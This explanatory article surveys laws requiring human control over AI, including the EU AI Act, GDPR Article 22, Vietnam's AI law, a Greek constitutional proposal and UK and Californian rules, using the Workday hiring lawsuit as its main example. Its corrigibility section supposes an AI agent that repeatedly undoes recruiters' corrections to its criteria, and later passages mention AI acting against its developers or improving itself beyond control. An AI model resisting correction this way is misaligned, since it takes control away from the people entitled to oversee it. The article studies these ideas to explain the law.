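# Legal principles requiring human control over AI systems

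## What it means for a law to require human control

Legal requirements for human control over artificial intelligence (AI) keep people in charge of AI systems, or at least answerable for them. The best-known are in the European Union's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are used for purposes the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as hiring or credit scoring. The EU's older data protection law partly overlaps with it, and governments have also written human control into military policy and ethical guidelines. But "human control" can refer to several different requirements, and an AI system can meet one while failing the others.

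Job screening is a good example. Surveys find that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a finance degree, has sued Workday, whose software screens job applications for employers. Judge Rita Lin summarised his allegations in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), United States District Court, N.D. California. Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none of them, including one whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard. He says he sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Workday calls the claims false, and no trial has tested them. The next step is a class-action hearing in March 2027, according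 to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

### Five things a law could demand

A legislature that wanted human control over that midnight rejection could declare, as a general principle, that AI must serve people. Recital 6 of the AI Act, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 6* (2024), states a version of this tool principle, that AI should be "a tool for people" with human well-being as the ultimate aim. The principle settles almost nothing in Mobley's case, because an employer overwhelmed with applications can say that the software serves its recruiters very well, and the rejected applicant can answer that it does not serve him.

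A stricter legislature could require a recruiter to make the decision before any rejection goes out. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) works roughly this way for decisions with serious effects on someone, which may not rest "solely on automated processing". Under such a rule, a rejection that arrives within the hour in the middle of the night would be evidence against the employer, because it suggests that no recruiter made the decision.

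An oversight duty is looser. The software may reject people by itself, but the employer must have it supervised by someone who can understand its output, disregard it and intervene. This overseer might notice that the software rejects applicants over forty unusually often without ever looking at Mobley's file. Article 14 of the AI Act is the leading example of an oversight duty.

A stop power is the authority to halt a system altogether. Article 26 of the Act obliges an employer to suspend a high-risk system if the employer has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, may present a risk of the kind the Act defines (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 79 lets a national authority order a risky system off the market if it breaks the Act's rules, as the Polish legal website In Principle explains in *Human oversight of AI systems*. A stop power does not require anyone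 to watch individual applications, but somebody has to discover a reason to use it.

Finally, the legislature could put no requirements on the software and instead name the party responsible for the harm. This is attribution, the issue in Mobley's lawsuit. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Workday argued that it simply provided a tool that applied the employers' own criteria. Lin rejected that argument at the pleading stage because the complaint plausibly described software that took part in deciding. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. Recital 6 uses the word "tool" to express human authority over the machine, whereas Workday used it to argue that the vendor should not be responsible for the result.

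A law that attributes an AI system's decisions to a firm gives the firm a reason to involve a person in those decisions, but does not require it to. The firm could respond instead by testing the software until it thinks no person is needed.

### Articles, recitals, guidelines and bills

The legal force of any of these demands depends on the kind of text that contains it. In the EU, human oversight has appeared in most of these kinds of text. In 2019 the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group, made "human agency and oversight" one of seven requirements. Such guidelines are soft law, which sets out general principles but binds nobody and gives a wronged person nothing to enforce. Koulu (2020) warned in *Human Control over Automation* that soft law can still shape later binding law by supplying the concepts that legislators use.

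Most regulators stopped at guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, while the EU went on to binding rules. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and for three years it was the equivalent of a bill, which showed what its drafters wanted but bound no one. The adopted Act includes the guidelines' idea of human control in both its articles and its recitals. The articles contain the binding duties, and the recitals, numbered paragraphs that come before the articles, give the reasons for them. Courts read articles in the light of recitals, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

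The difference has practical consequences under Article 26, which requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The website In Principle points out that, read literally, this specifies who the overseer must be if there is one, but not whether there must be one. In Principle concludes that there must. Recitals 66 and 73 treat oversight as necessary for safety, and Article 26 also requires users to follow the maker's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. This is the better reading, but it means that a central duty has to be inferred when one plain sentence in the article could have stated it.

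Even a binding article may not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems, including those for hiring, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the hiring rules. An applicant whom software rejects in the EU in December 2026 can therefore invoke the GDPR but not the Act's oversight duties. National law may help in the meantime, since the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets member states keep or pass rules that protect workers better.

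The Act also gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. In a case like Mobley's, the software company would be the provider and the employer the deployer. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, but this does not guarantee that anyone will. In Principle notes that the Act does not expressly require the system to be designed to stop working when nobody is supervising it. The deployer must assign people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are subject to it.

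Article 22 of the GDPR is different because it gives the affected person a right, which they can invoke without waiting for a regulator to act. However, they have to know when to use it. Experts quoted by Claims Journal think that many applicants do not know when an employer has used AI, and give this as one reason for the small number of lawsuits. The deployer's duty to inform applicants partly addresses this problem.

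### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Much of the writing on human control uses three phrases that engineers used before lawyers did. Koulu traces "human in the loop" to post-war research on aviation safety, which tried to decide which tasks to automate and which to leave to people. The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, acts, and takes in the result.

The 2019 guidelines list three arrangements, which In Principle explains by how much a person has to do. With a human in the loop, the process cannot finish unless a person takes an active part. A human on the loop monitors a process that runs by itself. A human in command decides whether, when and how to use the system, and reviews its results in bulk. If software sets pay rises, for instance, the person in command does not review each rise but checks that the overall pattern stays within an agreed level of parity.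 AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* gives much the same definitions. Usage is vaguer in the debate over military AI, where, according to DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), "in the loop" generally means only some degree of direct human involvement.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that researchers apply "in the loop" even to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test instead, which asks whether a decision would be made if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. If it would, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop and works like a switch.

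Two designs that look almost identical fall on opposite sides of this line. In one, the software sends a rejection only if the recruiter approves it. In the other, the software sends the rejection unless the recruiter vetoes it within a limited time. An influential scale of automation places these designs at adjacent levels. But if the recruiter is on holiday, the software sends no rejections under the first design and all of them under the second.

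People on the loop differ in when they can act. A recruiter watching a queue can stop a rejection before it goes out. An auditor who reads last month's logs can change only later decisions. Baum and Laux add a person who sets limits beforehand and revises them with experience, for example by forbidding the software to reject anyone over a gap in employment. Their scheme has no separate category for "in command", which seems to overlap with the work of the auditor and the limit-setter.

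The answer also depends on which decision is at issue. Workday maintains that its tools do not make hiring decisions. A manager who interviews the finalists is certainly in the loop when deciding whom to hire, but no person is in the loop if software by itself rejects applicants before the interviews. Mobley alleges that applicants advance only if they get past the screening algorithms, so for him the screening decision was the only one that mattered. A law that reserves "the decision" to a person has to specify which decision that is.

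Requiring a person's approval doesn't ensure that they review decisions carefully. Someone who must click "approve" on every rejection is in the loop by this definition, even if they click without reading. Baum and Laux think that a well-prepared person who can intervene may protect applicants better.

### Control, oversight and corrigibility

Regulations often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, but *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them. Control is the ability to determine what happens, exercised before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight is monitoring what a system does and intervening, often after the fact, to correct problems or change how the system runs in future. EU usage differs somewhat. Blocking a bad output in real time counts as control under the paper's definition, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act treats it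 as part of human oversight.

Corrigibility is a property of the machine. A corrigible system does not resist when the people entitled to correct, retrain or shut it down try to do so. Any of the three can exist without the others.

Manheim and Homewood's example of control without human oversight is the automation of fuel-injector pumps. The pumps work too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers fix their limits in advance. A pump has no aims that a correction could frustrate, so it is a poor test of corrigibility. A better test is a hypothetical employer that screens applicants with an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools over many steps with little human involvement. Whenever recruiters change the agent's criteria, it tries to restore the old ones, but it always fails because its account cannot edit the settings. The employer therefore controls the agent even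 though the agent is not corrigible and nobody oversees it or reads its logs.

Suppose the agent also has permission to edit the settings, and an outside auditor reads the logs a month later. The auditor provides oversight and gets some rejected applicants a second look, but the recruiters no longer determine who gets through, and the agent still undoes their corrections. An agent can also be corrigible without oversight or control. For example, it might be willing to stop if anyone told it to, but still be running after the only employee who knew about it has left the company.

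A legislature can order firms to control and oversee their AI systems, but it can make the systems themselves corrigible only by regulating the people who build them. Recital 73 of the AI Act suggests this approach. It calls, where appropriate, for systems that respond to human intervention and have built-in constraints they cannot override.

### The reasons people give

The most practical argument for human control is that people catch errors. In a 1951 list that Koulu describes as still influential, the psychologist Paul Fitts credited humans with better judgment and improvisation and machines with more speed and power. On this view, a recruiter may recognize that a gap in a CV was due to illness, which software would miss.

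The argument from dignity is separate and does not depend on accuracy. The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Koulu cites, wants to protect what is "uncountable, incalculable or incomputable about individual persons". Someone who holds this view may want a person to decide even when the software makes fewer mistakes.

Other writers start from accountability. Law holds people and organisations responsible, not machines, so someone must be answerable when things go wrong. In Koulu's account, the philosopher John Danaher argues from democratic authority that a legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it. This argument applies more strongly to courts and public agencies than to a private employer choosing staff.

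The remaining reason to require human control is that AI systems might act against the people who made them. Manheim and Homewood cite the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who told the US Senate that powerful AIs might act in ways their developers did not intend, with severe or even catastrophic results. Someone who worries mainly about this will care more about whether anyone can still shut the system down than about who signs a rejection letter.

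## AI as a tool that serves people: the general principle

The tool principle lets a legislature respond to all of these concerns without ranking them. Versions of it appear in EU law, in new statutes in Vietnam and Kazakhstan, and in a proposed amendment to the Greek constitution. Several international bodies have adopted related principles. The versions differ in what they protect and whom they bind.

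### The wording

Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act repeats the 2019 expert group's explanation that human agency and oversight means AI should be "a tool that serves people", respect their dignity and autonomy, and work in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee. Among the Act's articles, Article 1 comes closest to this idea, but it only lists promoting "human-centric" AI as one of the Act's purposes.

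Vietnam made the principle binding in Article 4 of its *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the National Assembly passed on 10 December 2025 and which took effect on 1 March 2026. In English translation, the article requires "ensuring that AI serves humans and does not replace human authority and responsibility". It also requires human control over, and the ability to intervene in, "all decisions and behaviors" of AI systems. The EU, Greek and international texts are much less demanding.

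The magazine Việt Nam Hội nhập calls this the law's supreme principle, but shortens it to AI serving people and not replacing them, which changes the meaning. Article 4 does not forbid a factory from replacing its quality inspectors with cameras, provided that someone at the factory can still overrule the cameras and is responsible for the products they pass.

Kazakhstan's AI law, in force since January 2026, also treats AI as a tool, and it grades systems by how autonomous they are. This lets a legislature require more of systems that act alone than of those that only give advice, whereas Vietnam's Article 4 applies the same wording to both.

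Greece's governing party, New Democracy (Νέα Δημοκρατία), tabled a one-sentence proposal on AI on 2 June 2026 in its *Αιτιολογική Έκθεση*, the explanatory report on its plans to revise the constitution. Under this proposal, AI "must serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", so as to reduce the risks and make use of the advantages. An earlier English version, in The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI*, is stronger than the Greek, with the advantages to be "fully realised".

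The sentence does not mention human authority, control or oversight. A benefits office might comply with it even if no official ever looked at a claim, as long as the payments were quick and correct. The wording is also odd for a legal duty because the subject of "must serve" is AI, which is not a legal person and cannot owe anyone anything. A court would have to work out whether the duty falls on the state, on companies or on both.

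The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, imposes duties on the states that join it. Article 7 obliges each state to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy, and Article 8 calls for oversight requirements suited to the context and the risks. The treaty leaves the content of those measures to the states. Each state can also choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or to use other appropriate means.

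The remaining two texts are soft law. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. It calls on organisations that develop or operate AI to build in safeguards such as a "capacity for human agency and oversight", and to ensure, where appropriate, that people can override, repair or safely retire a system that threatens undue harm. UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. It accepts that people will sometimes hand over control in limited contexts because a machine does the job better. However, humans must make that decision, and the machine can never take over ultimate human responsibility. UNESCO also says that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI.

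The phrase "tool, not master" does not appear in the EU, Vietnamese, Greek or international texts. This shorthand combines two ideas that the texts keep separate: that AI should work for people's benefit, and that people should keep authority over it. A trustee who manages a child's inheritance has to serve the child's interests, but the child cannot overrule the trustee's decisions. An AI system that ran a pension fund on the same terms could satisfy the Greek sentence, but it would fail Vietnam's Article 4, which contains both ideas.

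### What a principle does in law

General principles are most useful when a more specific rule is unclear. For example, the website In Principle used recitals to interpret Article 26 of the AI Act, concluding that it obliges deployers to have an overseer. In Vietnam's law, Article 4 could similarly help interpret Article 14, which requires the deployer of a high-risk system to ensure that people are able to intervene. Suppose that a hospital can intervene only by telephoning the software company and waiting. Article 14 does not specify whether this is enough. An inspector could cite Article 4 to argue that the hospital has given up its authority to the vendor.

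A principle also provides a basis for later rules. Vietnam's law leaves much to such rules. The government is to specify the risk categories and the duties for high-risk systems, and the prime minister is to list which systems count as high-risk. Article 26 of the law, in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), provides for a national AI ethics framework based on principles such as preventing harm and guaranteeing fairness. In the EU, Recital 27 makes the expert group's principles a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

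This function matters more in a constitution, because a government can cite a constitutional clause to defend a statute against a challenge. The Greek proposal leaves open whether the sentence on AI should go into Article 5, Article 5A or a new Article 5B. Article 5 protects, among other things, everyone's freedom to take part in economic life. If parliament later restricted how companies may use AI, a company could argue that the statute violated that freedom, and the government could reply that the constitution itself requires AI to serve society.

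A principle seldom gives a wronged person a claim to take to court. Nong, in *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Vietnam's law gives people no right to have an algorithmic decision explained, to object to a decision based solely or mainly on automated processing, or to ask for human review. It also has no detailed rules on compensation. If software rejected a job applicant in Hanoi, as Mobley says happened to him, she could quote Article 4 in a complaint, but the law gives her no procedure for making the employer look at her application again.

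The international texts do not help individuals much either. The OECD and UNESCO recommendations create no legal duties, and people will usually have to rely on the national law that puts the Council of Europe's treaty into effect. Greece would be a partial exception. Its courts must refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the constitution, so someone who already has a case could use the AI clause to challenge a statute that blocked it, but could not bring a case based on the clause alone.

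### A spam filter and a trading system

Article 4 of Vietnam's law has no exception for trivial systems. An email filter trained to recognise spam fits the law's definition of an AI system because it draws inferences from its input and produces decisions that affect a digital environment. It may make millions of these decisions a day, which raises the question of whether the law requires human control over each one.

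The article requires human control and the ability to intervene, but it does not mention approval. If a person had to approve every decision, the email company would have to hire people to read everyone's mail, which would defeat the purpose of the filter and invade its users' privacy. The English phrase "human control and intervention capabilities" could mean that people need only be capable of both. In the original Vietnamese of *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Quốc hội [National Assembly], 2025), the word for capability attaches only to intervention, so people must actually maintain control and also be able to intervene.

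A spam folder meets the second requirement fairly well, because the user can open it, recover a message and report the mistake. The user can't do this with messages that the mail server rejects before they reach the folder, or with those that the service has deleted after a few weeks. To comply literally, the company would have to keep every blocked message where a person could retrieve it, which would be expensive but possible. The company already meets the requirement to maintain control if setting the filter's rules counts as controlling every decision that follows from them, but otherwise it probably never could.

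A system that trades shares in thousandths of a second is a harder case, because each trade is over before anyone could read the order, let alone stop it. The firm can cap the price, the size of each order and the total loss, and install a switch that halts all trading. The caps are control in Manheim and Homewood's sense, like the preset limits on a fuel-injector pump. But neither the caps nor the switch lets a person intervene in a particular order. To allow that, the firm would have to delay every order by at least a few seconds, and the system would no longer be high-speed. Taken literally, Article 4 therefore bans high-speed trading by AI. It would be strange for a legislature to do this in a list of fundamental principles without mentioning financial markets.

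The rest of the law suggests that the National Assembly meant something narrower. Article 5 calls for regulation in proportion to risk, and the detailed duties follow that approach. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can supervise it and intervene. The Vietnamese text specifies that this applies to "the system" (*đối với hệ thống*), a phrase that the English translation omits. Article 14 does not mention "every decision", so a switch that stops the whole system might be enough. The trading system could be high-risk if it can cause significant damage to other people's legitimate interests. The law requires no overseer for a low-risk system such as the spam filter, but the authorities may require the provider and the deployer to explain themselves when there are signs that the system has broken the law or affected someone's rights.

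Nong also reads Article 4 narrowly. In Nong's summary, people must keep "meaningful oversight" and be able to intervene in AI systems' decisions, and the principle mainly concerns matters with significant legal or social consequences. This is the sensible reading, but it gives the word "all" very little effect.

How Article 4 is read might still matter under Article 7, which forbids anyone to obstruct, disable or falsify mechanisms for human supervision, intervention and control "as prescribed in this Law". If Article 4 counts as prescribing such mechanisms, an engineer who removes the off switch from a spam filter has committed a prohibited act. If only Article 14 counts, the prohibition is limited to high-risk systems. The second interpretation fits better with the law's aim of sparing low-risk systems "unnecessary obligations", but the text allows either.

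### The political statements of 2026

In the second half of 2026, heads of government began to state the principle in even broader terms. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote on 22 September that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (AsiaOne, 2026). On 30 November the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). China's president, Xi Jinping, has taken the same position, which was already in the Global AI Governance Initiative he announced in 2023.

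These leaders use almost the same words as Vietnam's Article 4, but at least Burnham had a different danger in mind. He worried that AI systems could soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement, in ways people might not understand or be able to control. A spam filter that deletes an invitation does not cause a loss of control in this sense.

Burnham's proposals are mostly international and mostly voluntary. He named four "guardrails", the first of which is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others are openness about risks, with quick reporting of incidents; checks on developers by independent experts; and public confidence that AI is a force for good. He hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" when the UK holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 cannot pass laws, and its agreements are generally not binding.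 The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

At home, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked AI companies to be transparent and responsible. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill may well limit the damage from AI-enabled attacks, but it does not put a person in control of an AI system.

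Wong's statement accompanied a joint declaration by Singapore, 19 other countries and the European Commission, led by Finland and Norway. The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols and governments for common standards. They also asked UN members to consider creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Wong wants to "bring more countries along", according to AsiaOne. The United States will be hard to persuade. On the day of Wong's post, President Trump repeated at the UN his view that warnings about AI safety are a hoax, and said he would not stifle the technology's growth.

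Vietnam has enacted a broader duty of human control than anything the British or Singaporean leader proposed to put into law, although the law's detailed rules cover much less than its general principle.

### Symbol or default rule

Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argued against vague constitutional clauses on AI in the Greek newspaper To Vima. A constitution exists to limit power, and Komaitis argues that AI has become a form of power because algorithms now influence who receives welfare, whom the tax office investigates and how the police behave. Komaitis says a clause that merely acknowledges AI would be "hollow symbolism" and wants enforceable duties instead. People should be able to challenge decisions that AI has influenced, and humans should remain legally and politically accountable for them. Independent bodies should be able to audit the systems, the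 state should act against bias before it does harm, and human judgment should prevail in life-altering decisions.

The sentence that New Democracy tabled contains none of these duties. Its defenders can answer that a constitution is the wrong place for them. The party describes a constitution as abstract by definition, and proposes to remove detailed provisions from other articles. Evripidis Stylianidis, who leads the revision for the government, calls the changes a long-term guardrail. A statute about today's hiring software may be useless for whatever a ministry buys in 2040, but a general clause would still apply. If no specific rule covered the new system, the ministry would have to explain how it serves freedom and prosperity, rather than simply argue that the law does not forbid it.

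The party's report praises Greece's 1975 constitution for protecting the natural environment at a time when few people thought of this as a constitutional matter, and credits the courts with giving the constitution new force. The country's highest administrative court has used the environmental article, Article 24, to block major projects, including a plan to divert the Acheloos river. But Article 24 makes environmental protection a duty of the state and a right of every person. Judges would have much less to work with in the AI sentence, because it doesn't specify who owes the duty or who holds a right.

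This weakness matters most for private companies. According to The Star, some Greek constitutional experts want a legal requirement that AI serve democracy because large technology platforms have enough data and power to escape effective public oversight. Rights in the Greek constitution also apply between private parties where appropriate, but the proposed sentence does not read like a right.

The argument about defaults works better for Vietnam than for Greece. Anyone introducing a new kind of AI system in Vietnam can learn from Article 4 that a person must keep authority over it and be able to intervene, even if no decree mentions such a system. The Greek sentence sets only a goal, freedom and prosperity, which almost any company will claim to be pursuing. Vietnam's weak point is enforcement, since mainly officials can insist on the default.

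Greece can still improve the wording of its AI clause, which the governing party presented as a proposed direction for the constitutional revision. In the second of two votes, on 16 September 2026, 161 members of parliament supported the clause, 95 opposed it and 37 voted "present", which Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) explains as declining to take a position for now. That was enough to send the clause to the next parliament, which will need 180 votes, three-fifths of the chamber, to adopt it because this parliament fell short of that number.

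## Decisions that only a person may make

Some legislatures, unlike Vietnam's National Assembly, have guaranteed people either a human decision or the right to ask for one. As early as 1978, a French law barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. An EU directive of 1995 applied a similar rule to other serious decisions, and Article 22 of the GDPR replaced that rule in 2018. Much of the argument since then has been about how much a person must do for a decision to count as theirs.

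### Article 22, element by element

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, gave the leading interpretation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. The court held that the article applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and its effect is serious enough.

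The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU reads the word broadly enough to include calculating someone's chance of repaying a loan. Recital 71 gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Mobley's rejection would clearly fit the recruitment example if he had applied in the EU and no recruiter had been involved.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, an employer can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions merely by having a recruiter click "approve". The recruiter's involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The recruiter needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

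Refusing someone a state benefit has a legal effect because it settles whether they are entitled to money. Refusing someone a job interview does not change anyone's legal position, but it is serious enough to count as similarly significant. A film recommendation has no legal effect and is not similarly significant.

The phrase "right not to be subject" in Article 22 of the GDPR left it unclear whether people had to object before the rule protected them. The CJEU held that they do not, because the article is a prohibition in principle. An employer that automates its rejections can therefore break the rule even if no applicant complains.

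Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision fully: the automation is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. Under every exception, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 22 therefore reserves fewer decisions to people than its opening sentence suggests. A lender that fits an exception can let software refuse a loan, as long as an employee reconsiders the refusal when the applicant asks.

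The scope of the contract exception depends on the meaning of "necessary". Under the narrow reading in the 2017 guidelines, automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. But the guidelines also say that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up a shortlist.

A pending EU proposal, the digital omnibus, would loosen this test by amending the GDPR. The European Commission put it forward in November 2025, and it is separate from the regulation that postponed parts of the AI Act. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the Commission's text moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that national governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seemed to have dropped that restructuring by March. But a smaller change survived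 in recital 38 of the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June. The recital would let a company relying on the contract exception fully automate a decision even if a human could have taken it. A bank could then let software refuse loans without having to explain why its loan officers could not make those decisions.

The Council announced its final position in October, and talks can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 is unchanged as of December 2026. Michael McGrath, the Commissioner responsible, denies that simplification means weaker protection (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*), but the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the proposal weakens the data rights of all workers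 in the EU (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*).

### When a credit score is the decision

OQ, the woman in the SCHUFA case, failed to get a loan after the agency sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions, much as Workday later argued that it only provided a tool. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

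The German court found that banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer whose score was too low. The CJEU concluded that the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score was solely automated because no person took part in calculating it, and it significantly affected OQ because a low score nearly always led to a refusal.

The CJEU was also worried about a gap in the law. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide this information, and the bank generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. In 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually used to reach the person's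 result.

Suppose that 200 people with low scores from an agency apply to a bank in one month, and a clerk refuses 196 of them. The clerk is in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, since no refusal goes out unless she acts. But 98% is surely "almost all cases", so the score is already an automated decision and the agency needs one of the exceptions. It has no contract with the applicants, and few of them will have given it explicit consent, so it probably needs a national law that authorises scoring. The German court seriously doubted that Germany's law was valid for this purpose.

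The bank may also have broken Article 22, depending on what the clerk does. If she sees only the score and spends twenty seconds on each file, her refusals are solely automated under the 2017 guidelines. If she reads payslips, calls applicants and can approve a loan against the score without asking a manager, the bank is probably outside Article 22, even if she refuses the same 196 people.

The 98% figure alone can't show whether the clerk is deferring to the score, as people often do with machines, or whether she and the software are both good at recognising bad risks. The CJEU did not have to decide between these explanations because it took the German court's findings as given. A bank could test this by having the clerk judge a sample of files before she sees the scores. If she would have approved forty of the 200 applicants without seeing their scores, the score is causing many of her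 refusals.

The judgment is less clear about a bank that calculates its own scores. The CJEU's broad definition of a decision seems to cover those scores. But the gap that worried the court does not arise, because the bank knows how its own software works, and the bank could argue that the ruling applies only when a separate agency calculates the score.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

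The UK kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", a definition the GDPR lacks. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

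The Act also lifts the general prohibition on fully automated decisions, except for those that use sensitive data, which it allows in only a few situations. An organisation may automate other significant decisions on almost any legal ground, as long as it informs the person and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The bank with the twenty-second clerk may be breaking the law from the start in the EU, whereas in the UK it mainly has to tell applicants about the automation and have someone reconsider refusals on request.

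Before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote guidance on AI that described meaningful involvement. Reviewers must weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. They must also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated. This leaves the bank to explain the 98%, which is sensible because an applicant can't find out how long the clerk looked at a file.

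As with Article 22, people have to know when to use these rights. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and finds that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. The committee, drawn from both houses of the UK parliament, wants a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator.

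### Suspending and dismissing workers

Turki notes that Uber drivers were among those who used the GDPR's right of access to defend their rights at work. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to make any decision that restricts, suspends or terminates the account or contract of someone who works through apps like Uber, or that does them equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exception for contracts or consent.

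The Directive does not list what this human must look at, but if an automated system made or supported a decision to suspend a driver's account, the platform must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. To write those reasons, a manager will need to know more than that the software flagged the driver. The driver can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated his rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law.

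California's No Robo Bosses Act applies beyond platforms. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first version, which also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reported that he thought it burdened businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". A narrower version, on discipline and dismissal, passed in August 2026. *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Hale, 2026) reported on 1 October that Newsom had signed it. Its requirements apply from 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

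From then on, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the system was the primary evaluator, a human must review and corroborate the decision, as *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026) explains. The worker has a right to know that the employer used AI and can ask to see the data behind the decision.

The word "corroborate" is important because it requires more than review. Suppose warehouse software recommends dismissing a packer for being slow. A manager who only confirms that the packer's recorded speed is low has reviewed the recommendation but not corroborated it. The manager would also need other evidence, such as a supervisor's account or proof that the packer's scanner was working. The Act would not help Mobley, because an employer that rejects an applicant is neither disciplining nor dismissing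 a worker.

Such a statute also has to specify which software it covers. A California Senate committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill quotes a definition from existing state law that excludes spam filters, firewalls and calculators. Vietnam's Article 4 would be much easier to apply with a similar list of exclusions.

### Refusals of medical treatment

Texas has gone furthest in keeping software out of a decision. Under a state law in force since September 2025, reviewers who determine for health insurers whether a treatment is medically necessary may not use an automated decision system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". The law's definition of such a system includes algorithms that only suggest or recommend a conclusion. The GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions does not apply if a doctor seriously considers a recommendation to refuse treatment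 and then agrees with it, but a Texas reviewer who did the same would violate the state law by using the recommendation.

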